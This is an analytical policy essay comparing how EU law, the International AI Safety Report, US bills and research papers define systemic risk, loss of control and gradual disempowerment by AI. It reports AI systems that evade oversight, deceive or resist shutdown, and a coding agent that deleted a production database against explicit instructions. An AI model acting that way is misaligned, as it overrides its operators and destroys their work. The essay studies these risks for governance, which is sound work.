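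Some measurements would be possible. Elsewhere in the Consensus, Casper and Mindermann want to track how far AI developers have automated their own research, using capital's share of research spending and how much of the researchers' work AI has taken over. Similar figures for the whole economy, or for a tax authority, would give some indication of how much those systems still depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues think people's influence rests on that dependence, though the figures would not measure how much influence people had lost.

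### Where the claim drops out

Two parts near the front of the Consensus are written for readers who are unlikely to read all of it, such as a minister's adviser. Neither part mentions gradual disempowerment.

The executive summary selects the research priorities that recent developments have made most important. It covers growing misuse, powerful models that anyone can download, and AI systems that resist oversight or undermine control. It discusses loss of control in connection with these systems, because AI that undermines control in tests may be an early warning, but it omits the gradual route to losing control.

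The second part, a note called "Research Priorities by Policy Area", is intended to inform research funding, standards and international coordination. It sorts the research into seven areas, from cyberattacks to child safety. One area combines loss of control with the oversight of automated AI development. It includes the assessment of control-undermining abilities and the setting of red lines from section 1.4, but omits the paragraph on gradual disempowerment. Its stated priority is to keep AI developers' own systems and processes accessible and controllable, which a developer could fully achieve even as the public lost influence over everything else.

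Another area is "AI agents in the economy". The note never refers to section 4.3, though one might expect it to appear here. The omission may be partly clerical, because an item on identifying agents, which section 4.3 covers, is numbered 4.1. But the emphasis also differs. The note describes doubts about reliability and security as "leading bottlenecks to adoption", and research that removes them as helping innovation as well as safety. In section 4.3, the danger is that economic competition from AI might disempower people. More reliable agents would make it easier for a business to do without staff, so success on the note's terms could bring that danger closer. The two are not inconsistent, since a government might want both reliable agents and institutions that protect people's influence, but the note gives it reasons to fund only the work on reliable agents.

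Much of this has an innocent explanation, since any summary leaves things out. These two also omit mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and aligning AI with people who disagree with one another, both of which get more space in the main text than gradual disempowerment does. The executive summary emphasises recent developments, and misuse produces incidents that researchers can count, while the slow loss of influence has produced nothing comparable. This is the most reasonable defence of narrow language, but it also means that summaries will keep leaving out a risk without incidents until it causes some.

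The scope of the Consensus adds to the difficulty. Casper and Mindermann limit it to technical research and exclude research on AI policy, as Tegmark and colleagues had done. Kulveit and colleagues ask for both technical research and new approaches to governance, and most of what they fear happens in institutions. The discussion that Casper and Mindermann recommend about keeping control of institutions therefore falls largely outside their own agenda. They apply the limit loosely, since they include adapting market mechanisms to AI, which looks a lot like policy research. In their conclusion, they write that technical solutions will be "far from sufficient", and that better tools do little by themselves to spread AI's benefits fairly or to check power.

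The Consensus therefore gives some support to each of the three views of official vocabulary. An existing term, loss of control, was broad enough to cover a collective loss with no clear way back, so a government-convened text can include the claim. The policy summary of the same text omits the claim, as we would expect under the second view. Because the Consensus binds nobody, it could name the idea with few consequences, so it remains unclear whether a regulator could do the same.

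### Other official texts

Two searches, one aimed at Hansard (the record of the British Parliament) and the other at news of parliamentary testimony, found no further official uses up to December 2026. This is poor evidence that none exist. The searches did not cover the European Union, Canada, the United States, research funding calls, the publications of AI safety institutes or the Chinese *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, and the phrase may well occur in some of these.

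Two British parliamentary texts from 2026 come near the subject, but both are about AI escaping its operators' control. In January, a speaker in the House of Lords (2026), the unelected upper chamber, asked the government to protect humanity from superintelligence, including the risk of extinction, and feared that only about five years might remain to do so. A House of Lords Library briefing covers a question about keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable", after the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight.

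The Archbishop of Canterbury moved a broader motion for the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) debate on 5 June, asking peers to take note of AI's impact "on human relationships and society". That wording lets speakers raise the economy, culture and the state together, but a motion to take note does not require the government to act.

A parliamentary committee has somewhat more force, because the government has to answer it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, gave ministers two months to respond. Its summary concentrates on the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. One of its examples is software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A tribunal could hear a complaint from one of those workers, but there may be no such complaint when an employer lawfully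 replaces a whole department with AI, which is the case that matters for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Individual rights offer some protection against gradual disempowerment, since people need free speech and a fair hearing to resist it, but they cannot make a government need its citizens' work.

The phrase had reached the mainstream press by October 2026, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) reported researchers' warnings that the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment was now. The headline describes the idea as one readers don't know, so there was still a practical reason to use familiar words.

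The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, is a useful comparison because it shares at least five contributors with the Singapore Consensus. They include Hu Naying of the Chinese government academy and Malcolm Murray of the organisation SaferAI. The document's chapter classifying the risks nevertheless does not use the phrase "gradual disempowerment". The conference is a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the Chinese government, but the document's conclusions are not binding and do not represent any country's position.

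The document sorts risks into five groups, none of which clearly covers a loss that is both slow and irreversible. Gradual disempowerment would therefore fall partly under two of them. Slow, cumulative effects on jobs, education and independent judgement belong to "Social Cognition and Structural Risks". Harms that are difficult to reverse belong mainly to "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", a group mostly concerned with loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

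As evidence for the slow group, World Internet Conference writers cite a Bank of Korea finding that employment among 15- to 29-year-olds fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in hiring. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the figures would measure lost work rather than lost influence.

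The classification also affects the proposed response. Because gradual harms leave more time to intervene, the writers recommend monitoring them over the long term and adjusting training, teaching and support for people changing jobs. They want safeguards against severe and irreversible harms in place before deployment. Kulveit and colleagues would dispute the first recommendation, because people may lose the means to intervene during the monitoring.

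## Systemic risk: one term with two definitions

"Systemic risk" may be the official term that sounds most like gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues also describe a danger that comes from whole systems rather than any one machine. But policymakers use the term in two senses. In European Union (EU) law, it means a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use it for risks from the widespread deployment of general-purpose AI across society and the economy, and note in a footnote that the EU uses the term differently.

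The two definitions have led to lists of systemic risks that do not overlap. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues classify the first three as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. Their own two systemic risks are labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy.

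The code's drafters had less freedom to define systemic risk, because they had to apply the definition that legislators had already written into the AI Act. The difference between the two definitions isn't due to ignorance, since Bengio chaired both the scientific assessment and one of the working groups that drafted the code, and Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Privitera and Marietje Schaake also worked on both.

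Both senses are newer than the one in finance, where systemic risk is the risk that failures will spread from one institution to another. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) quotes a definition by the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz that refers to successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Of the three meanings, the financial one is closest to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that losses in one societal system worsen losses in the others.

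### The EU definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in a single sentence, which has five parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
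- It must be a risk "having a significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact must be due to the models' reach, or to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects".
- The effects must be on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
- The risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model to the companies that build products on it.

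The opening examples in Recital 110 include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and negative effects on democratic processes and economic security. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes these examples and drew on them for its literature search. The recital also mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city, community or field of activity.

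Suppose thousands of companies and public offices each replace a few departments with AI over twenty years. Nothing goes wrong in any of them, but by the end the economy and the state no longer need most people. Could that be a systemic risk under the EU definition?

Much of the definition would fit gradual disempowerment, which affects society as a whole. Legislators included reach as a separate ground, so a model can count as a systemic risk because so many people use it. Ordinary deployments are also how a risk spreads along the value chain, from one model into thousands of products.

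The market clause is a little harder to interpret. Hacker and colleagues think it may reflect the Act's legal basis, which is the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, and they describe two readings. The narrow one covers only economic interests. They prefer a broader one, which treats the Union market as a creation of law based partly on fundamental rights. Mass displacement of workers would have a significant market impact on either reading, but a loss of political influence could qualify only on the broader one.

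The Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, in which people grow richer while losing influence, contains no obvious harm of the usual kind, so a regulator would have to treat the loss of influence itself as the harm, perhaps as damage to democratic processes.

The word "specific" causes the most trouble. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three interpretations:

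- *The kind of risk must be new.* Only the most advanced models may pose it. This would exclude displacement, since older models already replace some work. It would exclude cyberattacks too, which can hardly be what legislators intended.
- *The level of risk must be higher.* Older models may pose the same kind of risk, as long as the most advanced ones make it significantly more probable or more severe.
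- *The capability must merely be present.* An advanced model's risks count even if they come from something that many models can do, such as writing text. Displacement would qualify easily.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the higher-level interpretation prevails. The Act links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, assumes in its guidelines that ordinary text or image generation is not enough.

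On that interpretation, slow displacement could qualify, though perhaps only at the start. The first model that could run most of a tax office would raise the level of risk, because it would replace more people than a model that drafts the office's letters. A few years later, many cheaper models could probably do the same work. The newest model would then add little to the risk, and the risk would no longer be specific to it, even though most tax offices might only then be adopting such models. Hacker and colleagues describe a similar "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its classification when better ones appear, even though its use and risks have not changed. This defect is serious for dangers such as displacement, which grow as an old capability spreads, but minor for dangers that arrive with a new capability.

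The law also places its duties on the provider of each model, but no single provider causes the displacement. Each could accurately say that its customers would otherwise have bought a competitor's model. Hacker and colleagues want regulators to look beyond single models to several models that fail together, models built into platforms, and models built into institutions such as courts or police forces. Thousands of ordinary deployments would belong mainly to the last group, but the example they give for it is predictive policing that entrenches past discrimination, not an institution that stops needing people.

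Hacker and colleagues would identify systemic risk by the scale of the damage, collective harms that exceed the sum of individual ones, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets effects cascade. These criteria are considerably closer to gradual disempowerment than the definition in Article 3(65) is. Kulveit and colleagues quote Kasirzadeh's earlier work, so the resemblance may not be a coincidence.

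Their proposal also weakens the argument that official language must be narrow to be workable. They accept that legislators may have good reasons to impose duties on only a few models, such as sparing small companies or giving regulators a clear rule. But a law can limit the duties openly, without defining systemic risk so narrowly that it implies other models pose none.

The EU's Digital Services Act already obliges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. This duty applies regardless of how advanced their technology is, so a similar rule for AI would cover widely used older models. But it would still leave each company to do its own assessment, and a company can study the effects of its own product far more easily than the effects of a whole industry on the state.

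### How the list of risks shrank

The definition does not name particular risks, so the code of practice had to name them. The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and they published three drafts before the final text.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Signatories could identify further risks, and the draft's suggestions included effects on economic stability and human agency.

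The drafters also offered general terms for describing how a risk unfolds. A risk could be gradual or sudden, open or hidden, and intentional or unintentional. It could also have no clear actor behind it and involve feedback loops. Together, "gradual", "unintentional", "no clear actor" and "feedback loops" describe gradual disempowerment rather well, and the drafters offered these terms two months before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. However, the drafters did not apply that combination to any risk on their list.

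Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, criticized the emphasis in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the draft. It warned that risks with more recent evidence might receive too few resources or suffer from "an entirely model-level context-agnostic approach". The complaint was about harms already happening, but it applies equally to displacement, which depends almost entirely on context.

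By December 2024 the mandatory list had five entries. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged automated AI research into loss of control and renamed the combined risk "loss of human oversight". The entry still described powerful autonomous models that evade oversight or deceive people, though the new name sounds closer to a society that stops supervising its machines.

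Signatories could previously choose whether to consider human agency. Under this draft, they would commit to considering any large-scale negative effects on it, along with effects on economic stability. The draft also added a concern about many systems relying on a few models, so that one failure could affect them all.

The criteria for choosing risks, however, became less favourable to gradual disempowerment. The drafters removed "gradual" and now listed "high velocity" among the features of a systemic risk, meaning that harm can appear faster than anyone can respond. They also preferred risks that international frameworks already recognised and that a model's provider could meaningfully assess. These criteria are sensible for a code that companies have to follow, but they count against a slow process that nobody can observe from inside one company, however severe it becomes. The draft did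 keep compounding effects and add irreversibility, both of which are features of gradual disempowerment.

The largest cut came in March 2025, when the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced the mandatory list to the four risks that remain today. The draft made discrimination one of several other risks for "potential consideration", dropped human agency, and narrowed economic stability to "financial system stability". It also changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control", because stakeholders had found the original label clearer.

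The drafters said they shortened the list to keep only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the AI Act's definition requires. They also said that some of the removed risks were serious but "better addressed" by the Act's rules on AI systems or by EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. In their notes on the lists, they did not separately explain why they removed human agency from the list.

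The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, disputed both reasons. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that a model must be among the most advanced, and each risk must be traced to its advanced capabilities, even though, under the Act, risk also grows with a model's reach. It also cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This suggests that even discrimination can increase with capability. The same reasoning seems stronger for displacement, because a more capable model can do more of people's jobs.

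On the other laws, CDT points out that the platform rules apply to a model's provider only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine, and that most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights cover finished AI systems, not the models inside them. In a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the signatories told the Commission they feared the code would abandon fundamental rights and protections for children.

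Neither document was about gradual disempowerment, but the "other laws" argument is even weaker when applied to it. Data protection law at least protects privacy, whereas none of the laws the drafters named requires anyone to ask whether institutions still depend on people. The rules on digital markets restrain the power of a few large technology companies, which is relevant to who benefits from AI but not to whether the public keeps its influence.

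There is also a case against a longer list. In its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face raised concerns about defining risks outside an established scientific consensus. There is no such consensus on gradual disempowerment, so anyone who shares those concerns should probably have accepted the removal of human agency from the list.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the final text of July 2025, restored some of the breadth. It kept the four mandatory risks but now requires companies to draw on a list of examples when they look for additional ones. The list includes economic security, democratic processes and, for the first time, "risks from concentration of power", but it does not restore human agency.

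| Entry | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risks | Six | Five | Four | Four |
| Human agency | Optional suggestion | Signatories must consider it | Absent | Absent |
| Economic disruption | Optional, as economic stability and security | Signatories must consider economic stability | Optional, as financial system stability | Example to draw on, as economic security |
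| Concentrated power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Example to draw on |
| Human oversight | A factor that affects risk | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | A factor that affects risk | A factor that affects risk |

"Concentration of power" is a narrower term than "human agency." It fits the scenario that Tom Davidson found plausible, in which a small elite gains the power that most people lose. But if leaders also end up following their institutions' AI systems, nobody gains that power, and it has not become concentrated in any ordinary sense. "Human agency" could have covered both cases.

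### What a company must do about an unlisted risk

Under the final code, a conscientious company could include gradual disempowerment in its own list of systemic risks. It would start from the code's examples and add any other risks that might stem from its model. The code's instructions for identifying risks include extrapolating current adoption rates, one of the few that suit a slow process.

The company would then apply the tests in the definition. The drafters treat three characteristics as essential: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread along the value chain. Six others only contribute, including high velocity, cascading effects and being difficult or impossible to reverse. A permanent loss of influence that builds up through feedback would therefore fit the contributing characteristics well, but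 could still fail the essential requirement of being specific to high-impact capabilities.

If the risk qualified as systemic, the company would have to decide how much of it was acceptable. For the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability. It may use other criteria for a risk that doesn't suit tiers, so lacking a measure of public influence would not necessarily end the assessment. The company would still have to choose a remedy, and the code's examples include filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests and releasing the model in stages. These measures work against a user who wants a bioweapon but do little about an employer who wants invoices processed, because preventing that use would require the model to refuse ordinary office work.

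Companies also have little reason to look for additional risks. The AI evaluation organisation METR hosts *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample of the document that each signatory must write. The sample covers the four mandatory risks in detail and leaves the company to identify any others specific to its model's capabilities, which is a fair reading of the code. Identifying another risk creates more work for the company, and it can usually justify finding none by saying that other risks are not specific to its model's capabilities.

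The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can widen their scope without rewriting the code. Signatories must consider relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes, and must read the code together with the office's guidance. If the AI Office issued a notice describing the replacement of people in public administration as a possible systemic risk, every signatory would have to at least consider that risk.

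The people who led the drafting wanted enforcement to be narrower. In a statement published with the final text, they said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers and urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They feared the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would soon take in hundreds of models. Their concern was reasonable, since a small office cannot closely supervise that many. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about the wide use of unremarkable models, which a regime designed for a handful of exceptional ones will mostly miss.

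### How the Safety Reports sort the same material

The *International AI Safety Report* starts from deployment, which might seem to fit the argument better, but its first edition, published in January 2025, already classed loss of control as a malfunction rather than a systemic risk. The six systemic risks it listed were labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. The section on market concentration came closest to the financial meaning of the term because it covered failures that could spread when many sectors depend on a few models.

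For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept labour markets as a systemic risk, added human autonomy and dropped the other five categories. They did so partly because they had narrowed their focus to emerging risks, leaving broader concerns to other bodies such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. This brought the assessment closer to the EU's approach than the two definitions suggest, because a systemic risk now has to come from widespread deployment and also fall within the scope of a report on frontier AI.

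The change had mixed effects on how much of gradual disempowerment the assessment could cover. Human autonomy is closer to the subject than copyright is, although the evidence in that section mostly concerns individual users. Market concentration, however, was the natural place to discuss who holds power in an automated economy. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says it reviews impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power", but the edition has no section on concentration of power, as it does for the other two.

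Evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument would have to come from three sections of the 2026 edition. The labour section could show that employers need fewer people, the autonomy section that people rely on AI for their judgement, and the loss-of-control section that institutions give AI systems more authority. No section explains how each of these problems might worsen the others.

Cross-references could fix only part of this. They can lead a reader from the section on jobs to the one on autonomy, but each section would still assess its own evidence and judge severity on its own. A modest effect on employment and a modest effect on critical thinking would still be treated separately, and whether they reinforce each other would need its own empirical study. Bengio and colleagues might reasonably reply that there is almost no such research to summarise. If so, the arrangement of the chapters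 reflects a gap in the science as well as an editorial choice.

### Results on the five-part test

The table applies the test to each definition, and notes where surrounding texts add something that the definition lacks.

| Question | EU AI Act | *International AI Safety Report* 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses influence? | Partly: effects on "society as a whole" count, but the definition is about harm, not influence | Partly: the definition is about society, but the autonomy section is mostly about individuals |
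| Over what? | Partly: Recital 110 mentions democratic processes and economic security | Partly: society and the economy are affected, but control over them is not mentioned |
| By what cause? | Mostly fails: reach counts, but the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities | Mostly passes: widespread deployment is enough, though competition is not part of the definition |
| Do losses reinforce one another? | Not in the definition; Recital 110 mentions chain reactions, and the code mentions cascading effects | Not in the definition, and no section covers it |
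| Can people get it back? | Not in the definition; the code counts irreversibility as a contributing characteristic | Not in the definition |

The Safety Report's definition better captures the cause of gradual disempowerment, because it requires neither an exceptional model nor a malicious person. Cause most clearly separates gradual disempowerment from an AI takeover. The EU's texts better capture feedback and permanence, but they address these only in a recital and in a list of characteristics that cannot make a risk systemic by themselves. Only the EU definition carries legal duties, and its specificity requirement is the part most likely to keep those duties from covering a slow loss of influence.

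## Loss of control: whether the term covers control that people give away

Of the four risks that companies must assess under the EU's code of practice, loss of control seems most likely to include a slow loss of influence. In ordinary speech, a family can lose control of its business to a hostile buyer, or by leaving so many decisions to a manager that none of them knows enough to overrule the manager. Official definitions clearly cover AI that takes control. Whether they also cover control that people give away depends on what has to be out of control, whether an AI has to resist people, and whether people can get control back.

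### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path to regaining control". Control here means the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. The definition does not specify how people lose that ability, but the report distinguishes two ways.

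In *active* loss of control, an AI system undermines the people trying to control it, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In *passive* loss of control, people delegate important decisions to an AI system and then stop overseeing it, either because its decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to check, or because they trust it strongly and aren't required to check. Competition can lead companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

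*Gradual Disempowerment*, like the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, says that competition leads people to hand decisions to AI that isn't seeking power. The similarity isn't evidence that either influenced the other. They came out within days of each other, the report on 29 January 2025, and the British government's discussion paper had described much the same process in 2023.

Gradual disempowerment also differs from passive loss of control, which is a failure of oversight. In a tax office where AI assesses every return, a few well-trained officials might check its decisions, correct its mistakes and be able to switch it off. These officials would have control under the 2025 definition. But the government would no longer need the thousands of clerks whose cooperation it used to rely on, and if taxes on AI profits supplied most of its revenue, it would need ordinary taxpayers less too.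 Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen despite good oversight, without any loss of control in the 2025 sense, although poor oversight would make it worse.

People can also give control away on purpose. Bengio and colleagues noted that some AI researchers think humanity should cede control to superior AI systems, and quoted one who wrote that "we should not resist succession". A single person with a sufficiently capable system might do this by telling the system to resist interference and ignore all later requests. Bengio and colleagues counted this as active loss of control, because the system would then undermine human control. Their distinction between active and passive loss of control therefore depends on what the AI does, and control that people give away can count as either.

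Bengio and colleagues spent one paragraph on passive loss of control and most of the section on the active kind, which researchers discuss more often. They reported that experts agreed the systems of the time posed no meaningful risk of *active* loss of control, because those systems lacked the necessary capabilities. That finding doesn't extend to passive loss of control, which can happen even with a mediocre system if officials trust it too much. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study", so they had little evidence for judging that risk.

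The distinction can also disappear when officials turn to remedies. Before a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library explained both kinds of loss of control to peers. It then described two teams at Britain's AI Security Institute, one that designs ways to prevent AI systems from undermining human control and another that funds research on making systems follow human intentions. Both teams work on AI that misbehaves, and a minister could not learn from either team's work whether government departments were delegating too much.

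### A broader definition and a narrower section in 2026

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues changed the end of the definition of loss of control, which now says that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This small edit makes the definition fit gradual disempowerment considerably better. A country that had handed its payments, logistics and tax collection to AI might still have a working off switch for every system, and in that sense a clear path to regaining control. But if it used the switches, people would go hungry before anyone relearned the work. The British discussion paper had predicted that restoring human control would become harder in this way.

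However, a footnote limits the section to active loss of control. It describes the passive kind as scenarios in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance on AI "for decision-making or other important ...". This description is closer to Kulveit and colleagues than the 2025 paragraph was in that it is explicitly about society. But the footnote leaves out competition, which the earlier paragraph gave as a cause, and refers readers to the section on human autonomy, where Bengio and colleagues say they "partly" discuss similar scenarios. That section is mostly about individuals who delegate too much to AI, rather than societies that do.

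The section discusses competition elsewhere. Economic incentives, strategic pressures and the hope of a lasting advantage affect where people deploy AI, and may lead them to spend less on safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar pressures, but the section treats delegation as dangerous only because it gives a misaligned system an opportunity to cause harm. The section gives no reason to worry about how much people hand over to a well-behaved system.

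Bengio and colleagues had a reasonable excuse, because a scientific assessment can't review studies that nobody has done. But researchers have been slow to do them. Twenty-one months after the 2025 edition, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) described the passive kind, again attributing it to competitive pressure and strong trust, but examined only AI that undermines control without anyone intending it to. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering, uses the term more broadly. It cites Kulveit and colleagues and treats gradual disempowerment as a loss of control that takes years. The term can therefore cover gradual disempowerment, although those who use it usually study something else.

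### Definitions in laws and bills

Legislators have less room than scientists to leave a term's meaning open, because people must comply with what they write. The European Commission's code of practice defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". California enacted *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, without defining the term. In the same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a federal bill that defines it at length.

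| Text | What is out of control? | Must an AI resist people? | Can people regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report 2025 | One or more AI systems | No, although most of the section is about AI that does | "No clear path" |
| Safety Report 2026 | One or more AI systems | Not by definition, but the section covers only AI that undermines control | Only at extreme cost, or not at all |
| EU code of practice | A model | Not stated, but the listed causes concern the model's own traits and behaviour | Not stated |
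| California SB 53 | A frontier model | Not stated, except that one kind of catastrophic risk involves a model "evading" control | Not stated |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | An AI system | No, but it must misbehave in some way | Not stated |

The EU wording comes closest to allowing for control that people give away. An employer whose staff have forgotten how to do a job may be unable to direct a model reliably, even if the model does exactly what they ask. The code does not rule out this cause, because it lists deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals and other causes only as things from which the risk "may emerge". It also treats the level of human oversight and the number of business users as possible sources of systemic risk. In practice, however, each AI company assesses its own model, while the skills are lost among its customers' staff. A company that reads the definition alongside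 its examples will probably test for deception but not assess those skills.

SB 53 is much harder to apply to control that people give away. A developer must report loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", but that requires a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The gradual replacement of workers and officials involves no single incident and may injure nobody. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it would not cover a federal agency that lawfully replaced its staff with AI. Beginning in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. Loss of control is not among those definitions,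 so the yearly review is unlikely to broaden the term.

Hawley and Blumenthal give seven alternative tests. An AI system meets the definition if it does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals different from its designers' or operators';
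- subverts oversight or shutdown;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

These tests are very broad when applied to disobedient AI. A chatbot that ignored an instruction to keep its answers short would arguably meet the first one. But if an employer tells an AI system to take over the accounts department and it does exactly that, the system meets none of the first six tests, and it doesn't meet the last because the result was predictable.

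The senators list structural harm separately from loss of control. One of their "adverse AI incidents" is "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". "Erosion" suggests a slow process, and the item covers both the economy and people's political freedom, so it is closer to gradual disempowerment than the bill's definition of loss of control is. The item has weaknesses as a legal test. The "and" might mean that all three have to erode together, and "incident" is an odd word for a slow process. The Department of Energy would also have to estimate the likelihood of such incidents for each AI system separately, although the erosion would come from many systems at once. Still, the item shows that legislators can put a structural harm into a bill.

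A July draft of the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) weighs a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risks by the probability and size of each. This method could work against Kulveit and colleagues' concern that people will lose influence as AI replaces them. Cheaper production is likely to count as a benefit, and it is also why employers replace people. Unless catastrophic risk includes lost influence, a model that displaces more workers could be judged more favorably.

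None of the texts in the table treats an institution as the thing out of control, which affects what regaining control means. For harms that may be hard to reverse, World Internet Conference writers want people to keep the options of human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback and shutdown. Restoring an earlier version of the software would not bring back a tax office's former clerks or what they knew.

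### How Apollo Research mapped the scenarios

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published in November by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made the most thorough comparison of these definitions. It found no consensus on how capable an AI must be before people can lose control of it, on whether control is the same as oversight, or on whether the loss has to be permanent. Definitions from other industries did not help, because "loss of control" can mean a skid in the car industry and a missing radioactive source in the nuclear industry.

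Stix and colleagues looked most closely at the EU code and the 2025 Safety Report, and found that their definitions could start to apply at very different times. In one recent case, a coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the EU definition covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the system, while the Safety Report's definition excludes it because regaining control was easy. Stix and colleagues argued against the literal reading, since the code requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the Union market. They also pointed out that the Safety Report's phrase "no clear path" left it uncertain whether a very costly recovery would count. Three months later, the 2026 edition, whose writing group included Charlotte Stix, resolved this by including "extremely costly" recoveries in the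 definition.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers mean by the term in practice. They looked for scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI could cause an outcome, and found 40 that fit at least one of four official definitions: those in the EU code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. They then kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics and two involve failures of critical infrastructure. The other four are a major war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

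Stix and colleagues placed the 12 scenarios on a graph of severity (how many people a scenario affects, and how badly) against persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They divided the graph into three categories. *Deviation* covers minor, easily contained failures below a threshold of about $1.4 billion, which they adapted from an American national risk assessment. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage but can eventually be contained, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They classed eight scenarios as bounded and four as strict.

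Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of the graph. In a footnote to a passage that cites Kulveit and colleagues, they call it out of scope because of their methodology and the "uncertain nature" of disempowerment. The exclusion is understandable, since nobody has a credible estimate of what gradual disempowerment would cost. But even with a better estimate, the method would not suit the milder scenario, in which people lose influence while the economy grows.

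The reason is partly mathematical. The score for a scenario is

100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion),

so $1 of damage scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. The least costly scenario, at $30 billion, scores about 71. An outcome that makes the economy richer has no damage to put into the formula, and zero has no logarithm. Stix and colleagues also used the same estimate for both axes, because the literature says little about the cost of persistence. They consider the two roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted, which is plausible for a blackout or a pandemic, where a longer crisis generally costs more. It fails for a loss of influence that is permanent and cheap. Such a loss should be near the top of one axis and the bottom of the other, a part of the graph where this method can't put anything.

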